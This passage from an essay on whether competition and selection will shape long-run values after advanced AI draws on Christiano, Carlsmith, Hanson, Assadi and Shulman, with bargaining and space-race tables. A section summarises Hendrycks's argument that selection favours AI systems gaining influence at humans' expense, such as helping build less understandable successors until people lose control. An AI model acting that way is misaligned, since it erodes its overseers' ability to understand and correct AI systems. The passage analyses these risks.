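Decoupling deliberation from competition would stop competition from changing the competitors' values, but it would not stop selection among those values. If Alice's AI system grew faster than Bob's, her values would end up with more influence even if both had reflected calmly, so they would still need to agree on each one's share.

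Christiano also sees a difficulty with persuasion, for which he has no clean solution. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each can use the conversation to manipulate the other, which gives both a reason to race to become smarter. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but by the time they met again one of them might have turned hostile.

Christiano also worries about losing the discipline of competition. A community that reasons badly normally loses influence to communities that reason better. If its share were safe, it could spend vast resources on projects that nobody really wants. He still favours decoupling on balance, and suggests keeping some safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. The worry is stronger for a treaty that fixes everybody's share, because under such a treaty even the AI systems could not win or lose much.

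### Why the agreement would have to come early

This example again uses the two powers that start level, with A growing ten percentage points faster. It also keeps the assumptions that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of total resources and that war destroys a fifth of those resources. The table gives illustrative figures for the shares that B could hope to get in a settlement, depending on when the two sign.

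| Year of signing | A's share of resources by then | Share B could get in a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 22% to 42% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% to 30% |
| 30 | 95% | 4% to 24% |

By year 30, B's best possible deal is worse than its worst deal in year 0, so A gains by stalling if it knows it will grow faster. But A still has a reason to sign early, because B can see the same table. If B cares mostly about the long run, it would rather fight in year 0, when it can expect 40%, than wait for a deal that gives it at most 24%.

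A bargain is easier while neither side knows who will grow faster. Christiano gives the example of Alice and Bob, who would both have liked to promise each other respect before the result was clear, but lose the chance once it is. Suppose each power has an even chance of ending up with 95% or 5% of the stars. A power that mainly wants its own people to live well would much rather have half for certain. One that values every extra star equally would be indifferent, since the average is half either way, and would sign only to avoid the losses from conflict.

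Christiano notes that a precise deal made in a hurry may be far from the one people would have reached with more time. One of his suggestions, which he admits is odd, is to sign a minimal agreement first. The parties could agree to divide resources later according to a careful prediction of the deal they would have made without learning who won.

Delay may also bring in parties that do not want a deal. Two governments might manage to negotiate in year 0, but by year 30 there might be hundreds of independent groups, some made up of AI systems whose designers cared only about growth.

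### Actors who prefer the contest

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often treat as one. In the first, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. For example, two countries might build huge arsenals out of fear of each other, though both would prefer small ones, or several groups might race to settle space and burn most of the resources along the way, though all would prefer to go slower. Coordination could in principle prevent such contests, because nobody wants the waste. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of them, and he thinks better technology may make coordination much easier.

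Power-maximising values are the second problem. Carlsmith imagines a contest to settle galaxies in which burning up a whole galaxy makes the trip to the next one 1% faster. An AI system that only wanted to make paperclips would see this as a waste and gladly sign a treaty against it. An actor that values consuming resources as fast as possible would gain nothing from the treaty, since burning the galaxy is what it wants. If it also enjoyed making weapons, mutual disarmament would not appeal to it either. Restraint by slower actors would not shame it into following their example and would only help it win.

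Fearon excludes this case by assuming that states do not enjoy fighting for its own sake. In the first example, B can expect 0.32 from a war. If B also valued the fighting itself as much as an extra 0.2 of the stake, it would demand 0.52 to stay at peace, and the bargaining range would vanish. A milder taste for fighting would only narrow the range. Carlsmith similarly accepts that real actors would fall along a spectrum, and he expects competition to push them towards the extreme.

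Bargaining is somewhat more hopeful than Carlsmith suggests, because an actor that enjoys growth need not enjoy war. War destroys resources, so an actor that only wanted to consume as much as possible might prefer a guaranteed third of the galaxies to a war it would probably lose. It would consume its third, and the others would have to guard the border forever, but they would keep the rest. This bargain would work only if the others were strong enough to make war unattractive, which is another reason to act while such actors are small or do not yet exist.

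Where no bargain is possible, the others would have to prevent such actors from arising or contain them. They might ban the creation of minds with power-maximising values, or limit reproduction, military build-up, new technology and settlement in space. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him. People who call for more control tend to picture their preferred version, but they may get a totalitarian one, or a stagnant and incompetent one that crushes newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. Such control might also end experiment and discovery.

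He also doubts that enough control is possible. The controllers would have to foresee conflicts inside their own system, prevent drift in their own values and watch for selection at every level, from firms to ideas. And anyone who pursues growth as a means can come to value it as an end.

Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of control, at least over power-maximising values. He is unsure how bad a world full of power-maximisers would be. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit one another, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. But he thinks the chance that unlimited competition would be terrible is too high to accept.

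The tools used to enforce an agreement add to the danger. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copies of an AI system could enforce tyrannical rule as faithfully as minority rights. Governments that could reliably stop their citizens from rebelling against a war might find it easier to start one. A settlement strict enough to keep out every dangerous newcomer would have much the same powers as a world government, and people would have similar reasons to fear it.

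### The future a settlement would leave

After a settlement, each party's share in the mixture of values would reflect how well it would have done in a war. Groups without power, such as poor countries, animals and minds that do not exist yet, would get something only if a strong party cared about them. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose minimum shares on grounds of fairness, including a quadrillionth of the reachable universe for every person and perhaps a tenth of all resources for present-day humanity, but bargaining alone would not guarantee these.

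A mixture can still be much better for each party than its share suggests, because of *moral trade*, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less for something they care about more. Bostrom and Shulman compare three ways to divide the future: humans get everything, digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than people can get everything, or the digital minds get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would find the third option about 99.99% as good as the second. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% an enormous fortune. If the two sides gambled instead, each with an even chance of winning everything, each could expect only about half of what it wanted.

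The trade works because a small amount nearly satisfies one side. Two parties that both wanted as much of the universe as possible, for incompatible purposes, could gain little from such a trade beyond avoiding a war. But they might still trade if they cared about different places or times. For example, people who want the greatest total well-being usually do not care where or when it occurs, so they could take distant galaxies and leave the region around Earth to others.

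Parties with different values may also threaten each other when they bargain. If one party cares above all about preventing suffering, a ruthless rival can threaten to create minds that suffer unless it gets a larger share. The rival need not want the suffering, and if it carries out the threat, the result may be worse than if either party's values alone had prevailed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that extortion and brinkmanship can lead to major losses even among capable bargainers. They hope that AI systems able to make binding commitments could discourage such tactics, for instance by committing their owners never to give in. But a rival could use the same technology to make its threat binding, and whoever committed first would have the advantage. A treaty could outlaw such threats, though a party that expected to gain from them might demand a larger share in return for signing.

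## The view that competition would continue anyway

To stop selection, a dominant power or a treaty would have to be established, control growth wherever people or machines could settle, and keep doing so for as long as anyone might compete. People who expect selection to continue think at least one of these steps would fail. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about this since the 1990s, is unusual in thinking that the failure might not be a great loss.

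In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says a world government is fairly likely in the end, partly because people are very keen to decide their future collectively. But he thinks today's forms of government would run a whole world badly, meet resistance and probably not last.

### No state has ever ruled the world

Every state in history has had rivals or neighbours outside its control. Assadi adds that no organism has ever included all the others, at least since the beginning of life. But he also sees a trend towards larger units. Animals came after single cells, and ant colonies and wolf packs came later still. Foraging bands gave way to cities, then empires, then a world economy with one or a few superpowers. Extending that trend leads to a world government, so the record supports either forecast. The lack of a world state in the past is also weak evidence, because for most of history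 nobody had the technology to run one.

Today's global bodies have little power to compel countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and can withhold that help from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it cannot use force to stop the work. Hanson suggests that a world government could instead grow out of a single global elite, as policymakers in each country become reluctant to disagree much with their counterparts elsewhere.

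Even a very durable world government might only interrupt competition. Assadi imagines one that rules for a million years and then breaks up into competing states. A million years is more than three times as long as our species has existed, but it is only a tenth of one per cent of the time left if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a common rough estimate. However, the successor states would inherit the people and values the government left behind. This weakens the argument, because selection would resume from a starting point that the government had chosen.

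MacAskill uses his roulette wheel comparison to reply to all arguments from history, but it shows only that flux can end. His argument that it will end soon depends on AI removing the old causes of collapse. Even so, in his Forethought essay he expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

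Hanson answered an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but it decays, and the values built into it change. Immortality would not put anyone in charge either, since immortals could compete with each other. Hanson thinks a permanent takeover would need something like *foom*, in which a single AI grows from weak to overwhelming very quickly, and he doubts this will happen.

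These examples do not show whether AGI could keep values stable, because a firm cannot consult an unaltered copy of its founder, whereas the institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could consult one whenever a dispute arose. But Hanson thinks there are good reasons to expect that an AI system's values will not sit in a separate module that learning leaves unchanged. If he is right, the founders may never have a stable set of values to copy.

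### Assadi's lower bound

Any one of Assadi's three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination if there is no world government, or a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. Foragers in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, had a defensive advantage for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

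Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future if all three are missing. The chance of one therefore cannot be lower than the chance that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the product is about 0.29. Assadi gives no estimate of his own, but wants to show how confident a person would have to be to dismiss the possibility. Someone who gives each safeguard a 60% chance of appearing when the earlier ones have failed still gets a lower bound of about 6%, and would need to give each about 80% to get below 1%.

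The second and third numbers are conditional, which can matter a great deal. The distrust that prevented a world government would probably make a treaty less likely too, so someone who guessed the chance of a treaty in general would set the second number too low. The third number should be lower than a general guess, because a strong defensive advantage makes conquest harder, and a world without a world government is therefore more likely than average to be one where defence is easy.

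The formula also leaves out extinction and takeover by uncontrolled AI systems, because people could not compete after either one. If their combined chance is 10%, the 0.29 figure falls to about 0.26.

The product is only a minimum because a safeguard can exist and still fail. In the example above, there is a 71% chance that at least one safeguard appears. If one in five of those cases still ended in an evolutionary future, the total probability of such a future would rise from 29% to about 44%.

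A world government could fail to steer the long-run future because its leaders don't care about it, or because they don't know enough about what today's decisions will lead to much later. Assadi leaves open whether anyone could ever know that much.

A dominant power or an agreement might also arrive too late, because competition can change what people want. Suppose digital workers compete for a thousand years, employers copy the ones who most enjoy work, and the survivors then set up a world government. They might choose a future of endless work and be delighted with it, though almost nobody alive before the competition would have chosen it.

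The formula's weakest point is its premise that the outcome is unavoidable if none of the three safeguards is in place. Someone who thinks competition can continue without changing values would reject that premise. The formula also does not specify how long a safeguard has to last. A world government that lasted a century, for example, would count as a safeguard for that century.

### Why scarcity might return

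Modern life seems to show that people can often ignore competition. Many countries regulate nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and this probably slows their economic growth somewhat. Rich people have few children. Constitutions and religions last for centuries although they are not obviously the fittest available. In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), Brian Tomasik calls the present an "age of spandrels". In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of evolution that did not itself aid survival, and he thinks most art, science and social norms are roughly like this.

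Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* names the same period after the Aboriginal Australian idea of a time that sets the pattern for everything after it. He thinks people can now act on false beliefs and unhelpful values because they are rich enough to survive their mistakes, and that this wealth will not last. If income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. After only about 23,000 years at that rate, each atom would have to yield as much as today's entire world economy.

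Better technology only postpones this limit. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives an argument, which he associates with the engineer Eric Drexler, that under fixed laws of nature there is probably a best way to do any given task, such as growing food, so improvements must eventually become small. Hanson (2008) argues that we can see a million years ahead only by assuming that our descendants have long since reached such limits.

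If income stops growing and population does not, income per person falls towards subsistence, where people can only just support themselves. Birth rates are low in rich countries, but Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons that grow much faster than their neighbours. A group of 100,000 people that doubled every 20 years would reach eight billion in about 325 years. Digital minds could multiply far faster, since anyone with a spare computer could run another copy.

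The argument about birth rates depends on children keeping their parents' habits. If women in a group have six children each and two thirds of the children leave and have small families, the group does not grow. Assadi calls the question open and recommends the research note *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. The argument is stronger for digital minds, because a copy starts out with exactly the preferences of the original.

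Hanson forecasts that population will outgrow the economy "unless strong central controls prevent it". Scarcity is therefore a reason to expect selection in a divided world, but it doesn't show that a dominant power would fail to stop it. The prospect of scarcity also means that people who see no need for such controls, because life is comfortable without them, may be generalising from an unusual few centuries.

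### Small disadvantages over long periods

In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that competition limits people more the further ahead they plan. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can skip work and food and betray friends, but someone planning for a decade has to keep a job and stay on good terms with people. Similarly, a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can easily survive a year but may not survive several decades.

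The growth formula gives the same result. A country whose humane policy lowers its annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point will be about 10% smaller after a century than an otherwise identical rival. After 5,000 years it will be less than 1% of the rival's size. A policy can therefore seem sustainable for as long as anyone has records of it and still eventually lead to the country's elimination.

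Assadi argues that rapid technological change can hide such effects. Suppose an institution raises growth by half a percentage point a year and 1% of the world uses it. If a new technology makes it obsolete after 50 years, its share will have reached only about 1.3%. If technology stood still for 1,000 years, its share would reach about 60%. An observer in the first case would see mostly choice and imitation, even though selection was also operating.

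A slowdown in technology would help selection if rivals still exist, but after consolidation it would help the incumbent, because it would remove one of the usual causes of a regime's fall. This makes the timing of consolidation even more important.

### What an order without rivals loses

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson considers whether a world government would decay for lack of competition. Biospheres accumulate innovations, but the organisms in them grow old and die. Large software systems become harder to change because alterations tie together parts that used to be separate, until someone rewrites them from scratch. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Industries with many firms keep innovating, while those with very few innovate much less.

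In most of these cases, something outside the decaying system replaces it. A bad firm loses customers to a better one, and people can see from the better firm what the bad one was doing wrong. A world government would have no rival to replace it or learn from. Hanson does not claim to know whether it would behave more like a biosphere or an old firm, and he asks whether a very simple system with few connections between its parts would avoid decay.

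Hanson's evidence on firms is mixed. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, but their risk of dying does not seem to rise with age. Slow growth would do little harm to a government with no rivals to overtake it. Caplan, in a passage that Assadi quotes, argues that stagnation might even make a global totalitarian state more stable, because avoiding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous. Decay would bring selection back only if it broke the government into pieces. Hanson notes that empires have consistently risen and fallen, but those empires had neighbours, and a global government would not.

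Values could also drift inside a stable world government without any selection. Tomasik observes that selection on human values is currently fairly weak, apart from cases such as the Catholic Church, which forbids contraception, and the Shakers, who forbade having children. Values have nevertheless changed a great deal.

Hanson now sees this *cultural drift* as a danger in itself. If no rival culture is doing better, nothing weeds out habits that shrink a population or weaken its institutions. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he fears a world government run by *futarchy*, a system he favours in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If such a government's goal were to preserve itself and please its residents, it might block every rival while drift carried humanity comfortably towards extinction. In *Overcoming Bias*, he expects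 that under less competent governments civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find a way to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

People who fear a competent world government partly concede that competition could end, because the danger they see is that a single power could stop selection for a very long time.

### Selection among AI systems

A settlement between states would not by itself stop competition inside them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will shape AI systems too, because they meet its three conditions. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new systems from the designs, data and outputs of old ones, and firms and armies make the most copies of the systems they find most useful.

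*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, argues that this process often favours selfish traits, meaning those that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending anything. For example, an AI system might help engineers build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder to understand. The engineers keep the successor because it performs better, and people lose some control. After many such steps, society might depend on AI systems irreversibly.

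Firms that refuse to take part would face pressure to follow. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, told 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on global problems, that a group with an advantage eventually forces others to adopt its methods or lose their resources to it.

Two powers could therefore agree to keep their economies the same size while the AI systems running them became steadily less like what either side wanted. But people have more control over selection among AI systems than over natural selection among animals. Developers decide what to train for, buyers usually want products that obey them, and a government can ban a type of system that sells well. Still, each buyer has reason to care mainly about whether the product works and much less about how the whole market is changing. The argument is strongest where many firms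 or armies compete and weakest under a government that inspects every powerful system.

### Whether continued change would be bad

Hanson credits competition with most of what is good about life. It shaped animals with brains for at least half a billion years, and he thinks their lives were on average worth living. He also expects our descendants to be basically happy if they live near subsistence. He accepts that their values will differ from ours, much as he could accept a future in which people talked mostly by text and gradually lost interest in music. He would not hand the world to a single power to prevent such changes.

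He does expect some changes that many people would find disturbing. In *On Evolved Values* he predicted that our descendants would come to know, directly and abstractly, that what they want is more descendants. He partly took this back in *More On Evolved Values*, where he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary whose job is to make a good impression. A deeper part of the mind might pursue descendants while the conscious part kept claiming nobler aims.

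Dafoe coined the term *value erosion* for the opposite worry, that competition will permanently and drastically reduce how good the future can be. Assadi explains that this could happen even in a good future, if that future were far worse than it could have been. It would be odd if what spreads under competition perfectly matched what is good. If the best possible futures are many times better than good ones, even a modest mismatch could lose most of the future's potential value. Hanson's record of worthwhile lives does not answer this worry, because a life can be worth living and still be far worse than the best available alternative.

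Tomasik holds that Darwinian competition ultimately caused all the world's suffering. He thinks that if scarcity returns, concern for the powerless will probably fade and turn out to have been an anomaly between two long periods of egoism. But he does not expect suffering to end if competition does, because a unified civilisation might simulate Darwinian life on an enormous scale or run learning programs that suffer.

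It is also unclear how much anyone could do about value erosion. Assadi measures its *tractability* by how much less likely it would be if people made a reasonable effort to prevent it than if nobody tried. He suspects the difference is small, because value erosion is most likely if decision makers have little power over history, and in that case their efforts to prevent it would also achieve little.

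Those efforts also carry risks. In his 2022 book, MacAskill suggests laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce this could impose its own values, and he guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under open competition. MacAskill acknowledges part of the problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox", when he says that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Assadi, who also worries about global tyranny, suggests that it may be more promising to promote coordination among several powers than a world government.

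## The view that competition need not change values

Assadi's lower bound treats an evolutionary future as certain if there is no world government, strong agreement or strong defensive advantage. Some researchers would reject that step because they think capable actors with very different aims would compete in much the same way, so competition would not favor some values over others. Values would then keep roughly the shares they started with, even if nobody ever ruled the world or signed a treaty.

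Suppose A wants to fill the universe with happy people and B wants to fill it with paperclips. Neither can do much until it has energy, computers, allies and protection from attack. A can therefore copy how B gets these things and put off making happy people until nobody can take its resources away. The two then differ only in what they do at the end.

### Copying, waiting and spending

Christiano set out this idea in 2019 as the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an AI with unintended goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that would win a similar amount of flexible influence, which they could later use for whatever they want. He proposes assuming this for the sake of argument, and suggests that researchers could try to make it true.

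The name comes from a mathematical proof about some two-player games, such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a sure way to win. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan as if moving second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such plan. The proof works only if the two sides have the same options and having more never hurts. Competition over the future meets these conditions roughly at best.

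People would not have to carry out the strategies themselves, just as Alice and Bob do not in Christiano's example of decoupling. Carlsmith expects AI systems to outcompete people at almost every kind of work in the long run, but human values could stay competitive if AI systems worked faithfully for people.

Christiano (2013) argued in *Why might the future be good?* that natural selection does not favour selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has grounds to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from expanding unchecked.

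He thinks history looks different because animals cannot plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution gave them direct drives to eat and breed. People plan better but cannot copy their values into their successors. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation that keeps hiring slowly drifts back towards the values of the people available to hire. AI systems that could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values would have neither limit.

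Selection would still favour patience. Investors who are willing to wait end up with more of the wealth, so the most influential people in a thousand years would be the heirs of those who care today about what happens then. People's wishes for the long run would outlast their wishes about their own near future.

Christiano expects people's long-run wishes to be fairly kind, partly because people's concern for others tends to widen once their own basic needs are met. He guesses that he would judge a mixture of everyone's long-run wishes to be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

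### Where copying might fail

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false, and he lists several ways good values could put even an actor that plans well at a disadvantage.

A group with moral limits on its methods cannot copy every strategy. If the strongest strategy involves lying to allies or bombing cities, a group that refuses to do either must use its next-best plan. The size of this disadvantage depends on how much better the forbidden plan is. Moral limits can also help, since a group known for keeping its word can make agreements that a known liar cannot.

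Some strategies do harm even when they succeed. Suppose the cheapest digital workers are miserable. B, which cares only about paperclips, loses nothing by using them. A must either use them too, and create suffering it wanted to prevent, or pay more for contented workers and grow more slowly. Political systems raise the same problem. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have competed well for about a century, which is a small sample for concluding that no crueller system would do better.

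Human bodies are another weak point, because a rival made only of machines could release an engineered plague and its human opponents could not safely do the same. Keeping people alive also takes resources, though a fixed amount becomes a tiny share of a fast-growing economy. The danger is therefore greatest early on, while protecting people takes a larger share of resources and they all live on one planet.

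An actor that does not mind what its successors want can skip checking their values. It can try out new kinds of mind at once and send copies of itself everywhere while a more careful rival is still testing. A reader of *Why might the future be good?* asked why anyone should expect planners with stable values to win or even survive such competition. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it wins an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. The reader then explained that the planners people can build in time may be too inefficient to survive against other designs, except perhaps as a singleton.

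Carelessness helps an actor compete only up to a point, because an actor that ignores its successors' values also leaves fewer successors like itself. Competition might therefore favour a moderate level of stability in values. That level could be lowest at a frontier, where actors gain by claiming resources quickly and new technology makes successors hard to check. One critic who argues along these lines sees a more than 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

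The critic's argument is somewhat stronger if values and strategies are hard to separate. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, Millidge traces human values to the competition for scarce resources that shaped all complex life. Values with that origin may be partly survival strategies, which change when the conditions for survival change.

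Persuasion may also favour some values over others. If B's message is easier to believe than A's, A can copy all of B's advertising methods and still lose converts.

Less reflective rivals can move sooner. One group may spend years asking whether a new kind of worker can suffer while a rival never asks, even if the rival would have shared the concern on reflection. Wei Dai raises a related worry. People plan worse than an ideal strategist would, so an AI system that defers to its owners may repeat their errors, which rivals can exploit. Christiano answers that owners can ask the system for flexible influence that stays under their control, and leave the rest of the planning to it. But he also fears that some people will hand their resources to an AI system with bad goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

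Power-maximising values are the hardest case for Carlsmith, and treaties help less against them. A power-maximiser never moves on to using its resources for something else, and it will burn any amount of them for a little more speed.

Carlsmith admits that he can imagine any rival that would beat A, and that real competition may never produce such a rival. Many of A's actual rivals may also have scruples, or frail bodies to protect. Even so, it would be surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over one's own.

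### How much a small handicap matters

Whether these failures are serious depends on the size of the handicap, how it compounds and how long the competition lasts. The figures below are calculated from simple assumptions and are not forecasts.

Suppose A and B start equal, and A grows continuously at 2% a year while B grows at 1.98%. A will be 1.22 times as large as B after 1,000 years and 7.4 times as large after 10,000 years.

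But 10,000 years of growth at 2% would multiply A's economy by about 10^87, far more than the 10^70 or so atoms in our galaxy. Growth would almost certainly stop sooner, and the gap would stop widening when it did. The amount of growth still to come therefore matters more than the number of years. If B's growth rate is lower than A's by a fraction h, and A grows by a total factor of F before growth stops, the final ratio of A to B is

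e^((a−b)t) = e^(hat) = F^h

In the example, h is 0.01, because 1.98% is one hundredth lower than 2%.

If a group's growth rate is proportional to the share of its output that it reinvests, and A reinvests everything, then h is the share of its output that B spends on things it values along the way. The table gives B's final share of the combined economy if the two start equal. The first row is roughly the growth needed to go from the energy people use today to the whole output of the Sun.

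| Total growth before it stops | B spends 0.1% along the way | B spends 1% | B spends 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 49% | 43% | 5% |
| 10^30 | 48% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10^70 | 46% | 17% | 0.00001% |

Spending a tenth of output is ruinous even if nobody leaves the Solar System, so the strategy depends on waiting. Spending a thousandth would put B at almost no disadvantage. Once an economy had grown a thousandfold, a thousandth of its output would equal everything people produce today, so B could support a large population in comfort and still keep up. The period before that would be difficult, because people now consume most of what they produce.

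A one-time loss does not compound. If B wastes half its wealth at the start and then matches A's growth, its share falls from 50% to 33% and stays there. Christiano allows that AI systems with unintended goals might gain a one-time advantage because they may care more about the long run than people do. Dai replies that even a one-time loss could remove much of the future's potential value.

### Carrying values into space

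Most of the growth in the lower rows of the table would have to happen outside the Solar System, where competition would depend partly on speed. In 2012 Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. Both send probes that land, build more probes and move on.

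Such a probe would need an AI system, star maps and an enormous store of technical knowledge. Shulman suggests that an instruction to eventually make happy lives might enlarge this store by one part in a billion. The probe need not carry the full instruction, since it could follow orders sent later. This would also let a civilisation launch probes before it has finished reflecting on its values. Engines, shielding and fuel would probably far outweigh the memory, so he guesses that the instruction might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind a probe without the instruction, or about four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Collisions and uneven gaps between stars would affect its progress far more.

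Shulman's trillionth is a guess, but even a 1% penalty would do little harm if the two civilisations went separate ways. The volume each can claim by a given date grows with the cube of its speed, so a civilisation that is 1% faster claims about 3% more. If they share a route, however, the faster one arrives first almost everywhere.

The next table is for two civilisations that start ten light years apart, leave at the same moment and spread in every direction, with each star system going to whichever reaches it first. The table leaves out stops along the way. The expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. The table sets that limit at 15 billion light years, close to the figure in *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), and otherwise treats space as static.

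| Speed penalty | What the slower civilisation gets |
|---|---|
| 1% | a region about 1,000 light years across |
| One part in a million | a region about 10 million light years across |
| One part in a billion | about 4% of reachable space |
| One part in ten billion | about 44% |
| One part in a trillion | almost exactly half |

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation 1% slower would lose nearly all of its own galaxy. Shulman's payload passes this test easily. A civilisation that insisted on sending living people in heavy ships would almost certainly fail it, unless it first sent fast probes to claim the territory.

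Differences in wealth could matter as much as differences in values. Sandberg finds that if two groups from the same species race openly, the one with more resources wins every target, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same places and use the surplus to send them faster. In his simplest model, a group that puts half its resources into probes and half into energy reaches 87% of the speed of light. A rival with 1% more resources that sent the same probes would reach a destination a billion light years away about 3.8 million years sooner.

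This is a problem for the strategy-stealing argument, according to which B should get a share in proportion to its resources. In an open race, B could start with 49.75% of the resources, copy A's strategy perfectly and still end up with almost nothing.

Sandberg also describes some ways the weaker group might overcome its disadvantage. Collisions with dust may set a top speed, and neither side has an advantage once both reach it. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets and launch faster probes at those, though the stronger could do the same if it knew. The weaker group could also launch early and in secret. But over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for launching a year later, so later probes might overtake those of a group that launched before its technology matured.

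### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) reaches a bleaker conclusion about settlement. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land gets it. He also assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies act independently, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front of the expansion.

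Suppose each colony at the front regularly founded two more. Some could found fewer colonies in exchange for speed, by leaving sooner or building better seeds, and their descendants would pull ahead. This would repeat at each new front until each leading colony launched a great many seeds and, on average, only one survived to found another colony. The colonists would then use all their resources to stay in front. Few would remain behind, and those who did would hurry to catch up, leaving large quiet regions with vast unused resources.

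Defence dominance alone would not prevent this waste, which comes from the race to be first, since Hanson already assumes that the first to land keeps the oasis. Policing the race would also be difficult. In a March 1998 mailing-list post, he reasons that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

Shulman accepts that the civilisation that wants happy lives would also burn resources for speed at first, because the extra star systems it won would justify this. But the reachable universe is finite, so burning a system gains less as the empty ones run out, and there is no reason to burn the last ones. A civilisation with a purpose would then stop and use its remaining resources for that purpose, whereas power-maximisers would carry on. Its probes could also correct errors by comparing redundant copies of their instructions,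 which would remove most of the mutation that Hanson's selection depends on. One reader accepted this reasoning for anyone who controls a large part of the initial frontier, but warned that acting on it takes great foresight and self-control.

How much values change also depends on the number of generations. Sandberg points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many chances to act, while he and a colleague have proposed sending probes directly to other galaxies. Crossing a billion light years takes 100 million generations in hops of ten light years, but only 100 in hops of ten million. If values changed a little at each landing, Hanson's wave would end up with whatever values suited the frontier, while a wave with few landings would mostly keep its original values.

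### Whether settlers could keep what they claimed

The arithmetic so far depends on B's holdings being safe. If A could seize them, the contest would continue after growth stopped, and F^h would no longer limit the damage. If defence were dominant, each side would keep what it had claimed. B could then stop competing and spend its resources on happy people.

Several researchers expect star systems to be easy to defend against each other. An attacker has to carry weapons across light years, while a defender already has a star's worth of energy and material and may need only a small fraction of it for protection. Sandberg adds that a defender could threaten to destroy everything in the system before losing it. If the defender did so, the attacker would have used resources on the journey and gained none, so attacking would be irrational unless the attacker wanted something other than resources,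 such as destruction for its own sake.

Carlsmith, who claims no expertise in the physics, is surprised at how confidently people tell him that space warfare will favour defenders. If it does not favour them, power-maximisers could happily keep building weapons indefinitely, and everyone else would have to divert resources from other things they want to keep up.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks defence dominance in most respects is about 80% likely, and concludes that leaving power-maximisers unchecked would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter concedes that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they are too large to dodge. A small group might also be able to set off a chain reaction such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The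 commenter puts the chance that someone could cause this at about 40%, and considers it a separate danger needing its own precautions.

The 20% figure seems to assume that power-maximisers do almost no damage if defence is easy. That is reasonable if they start small and are no faster than anyone else. If they reached a third of the reachable stars first and kept them, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2, or about 47%, even before counting vacuum decay. If they were even a millionth faster on shared routes, easy defence would protect the stars they claimed as well as everyone else's.

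### How strong selection would have to be

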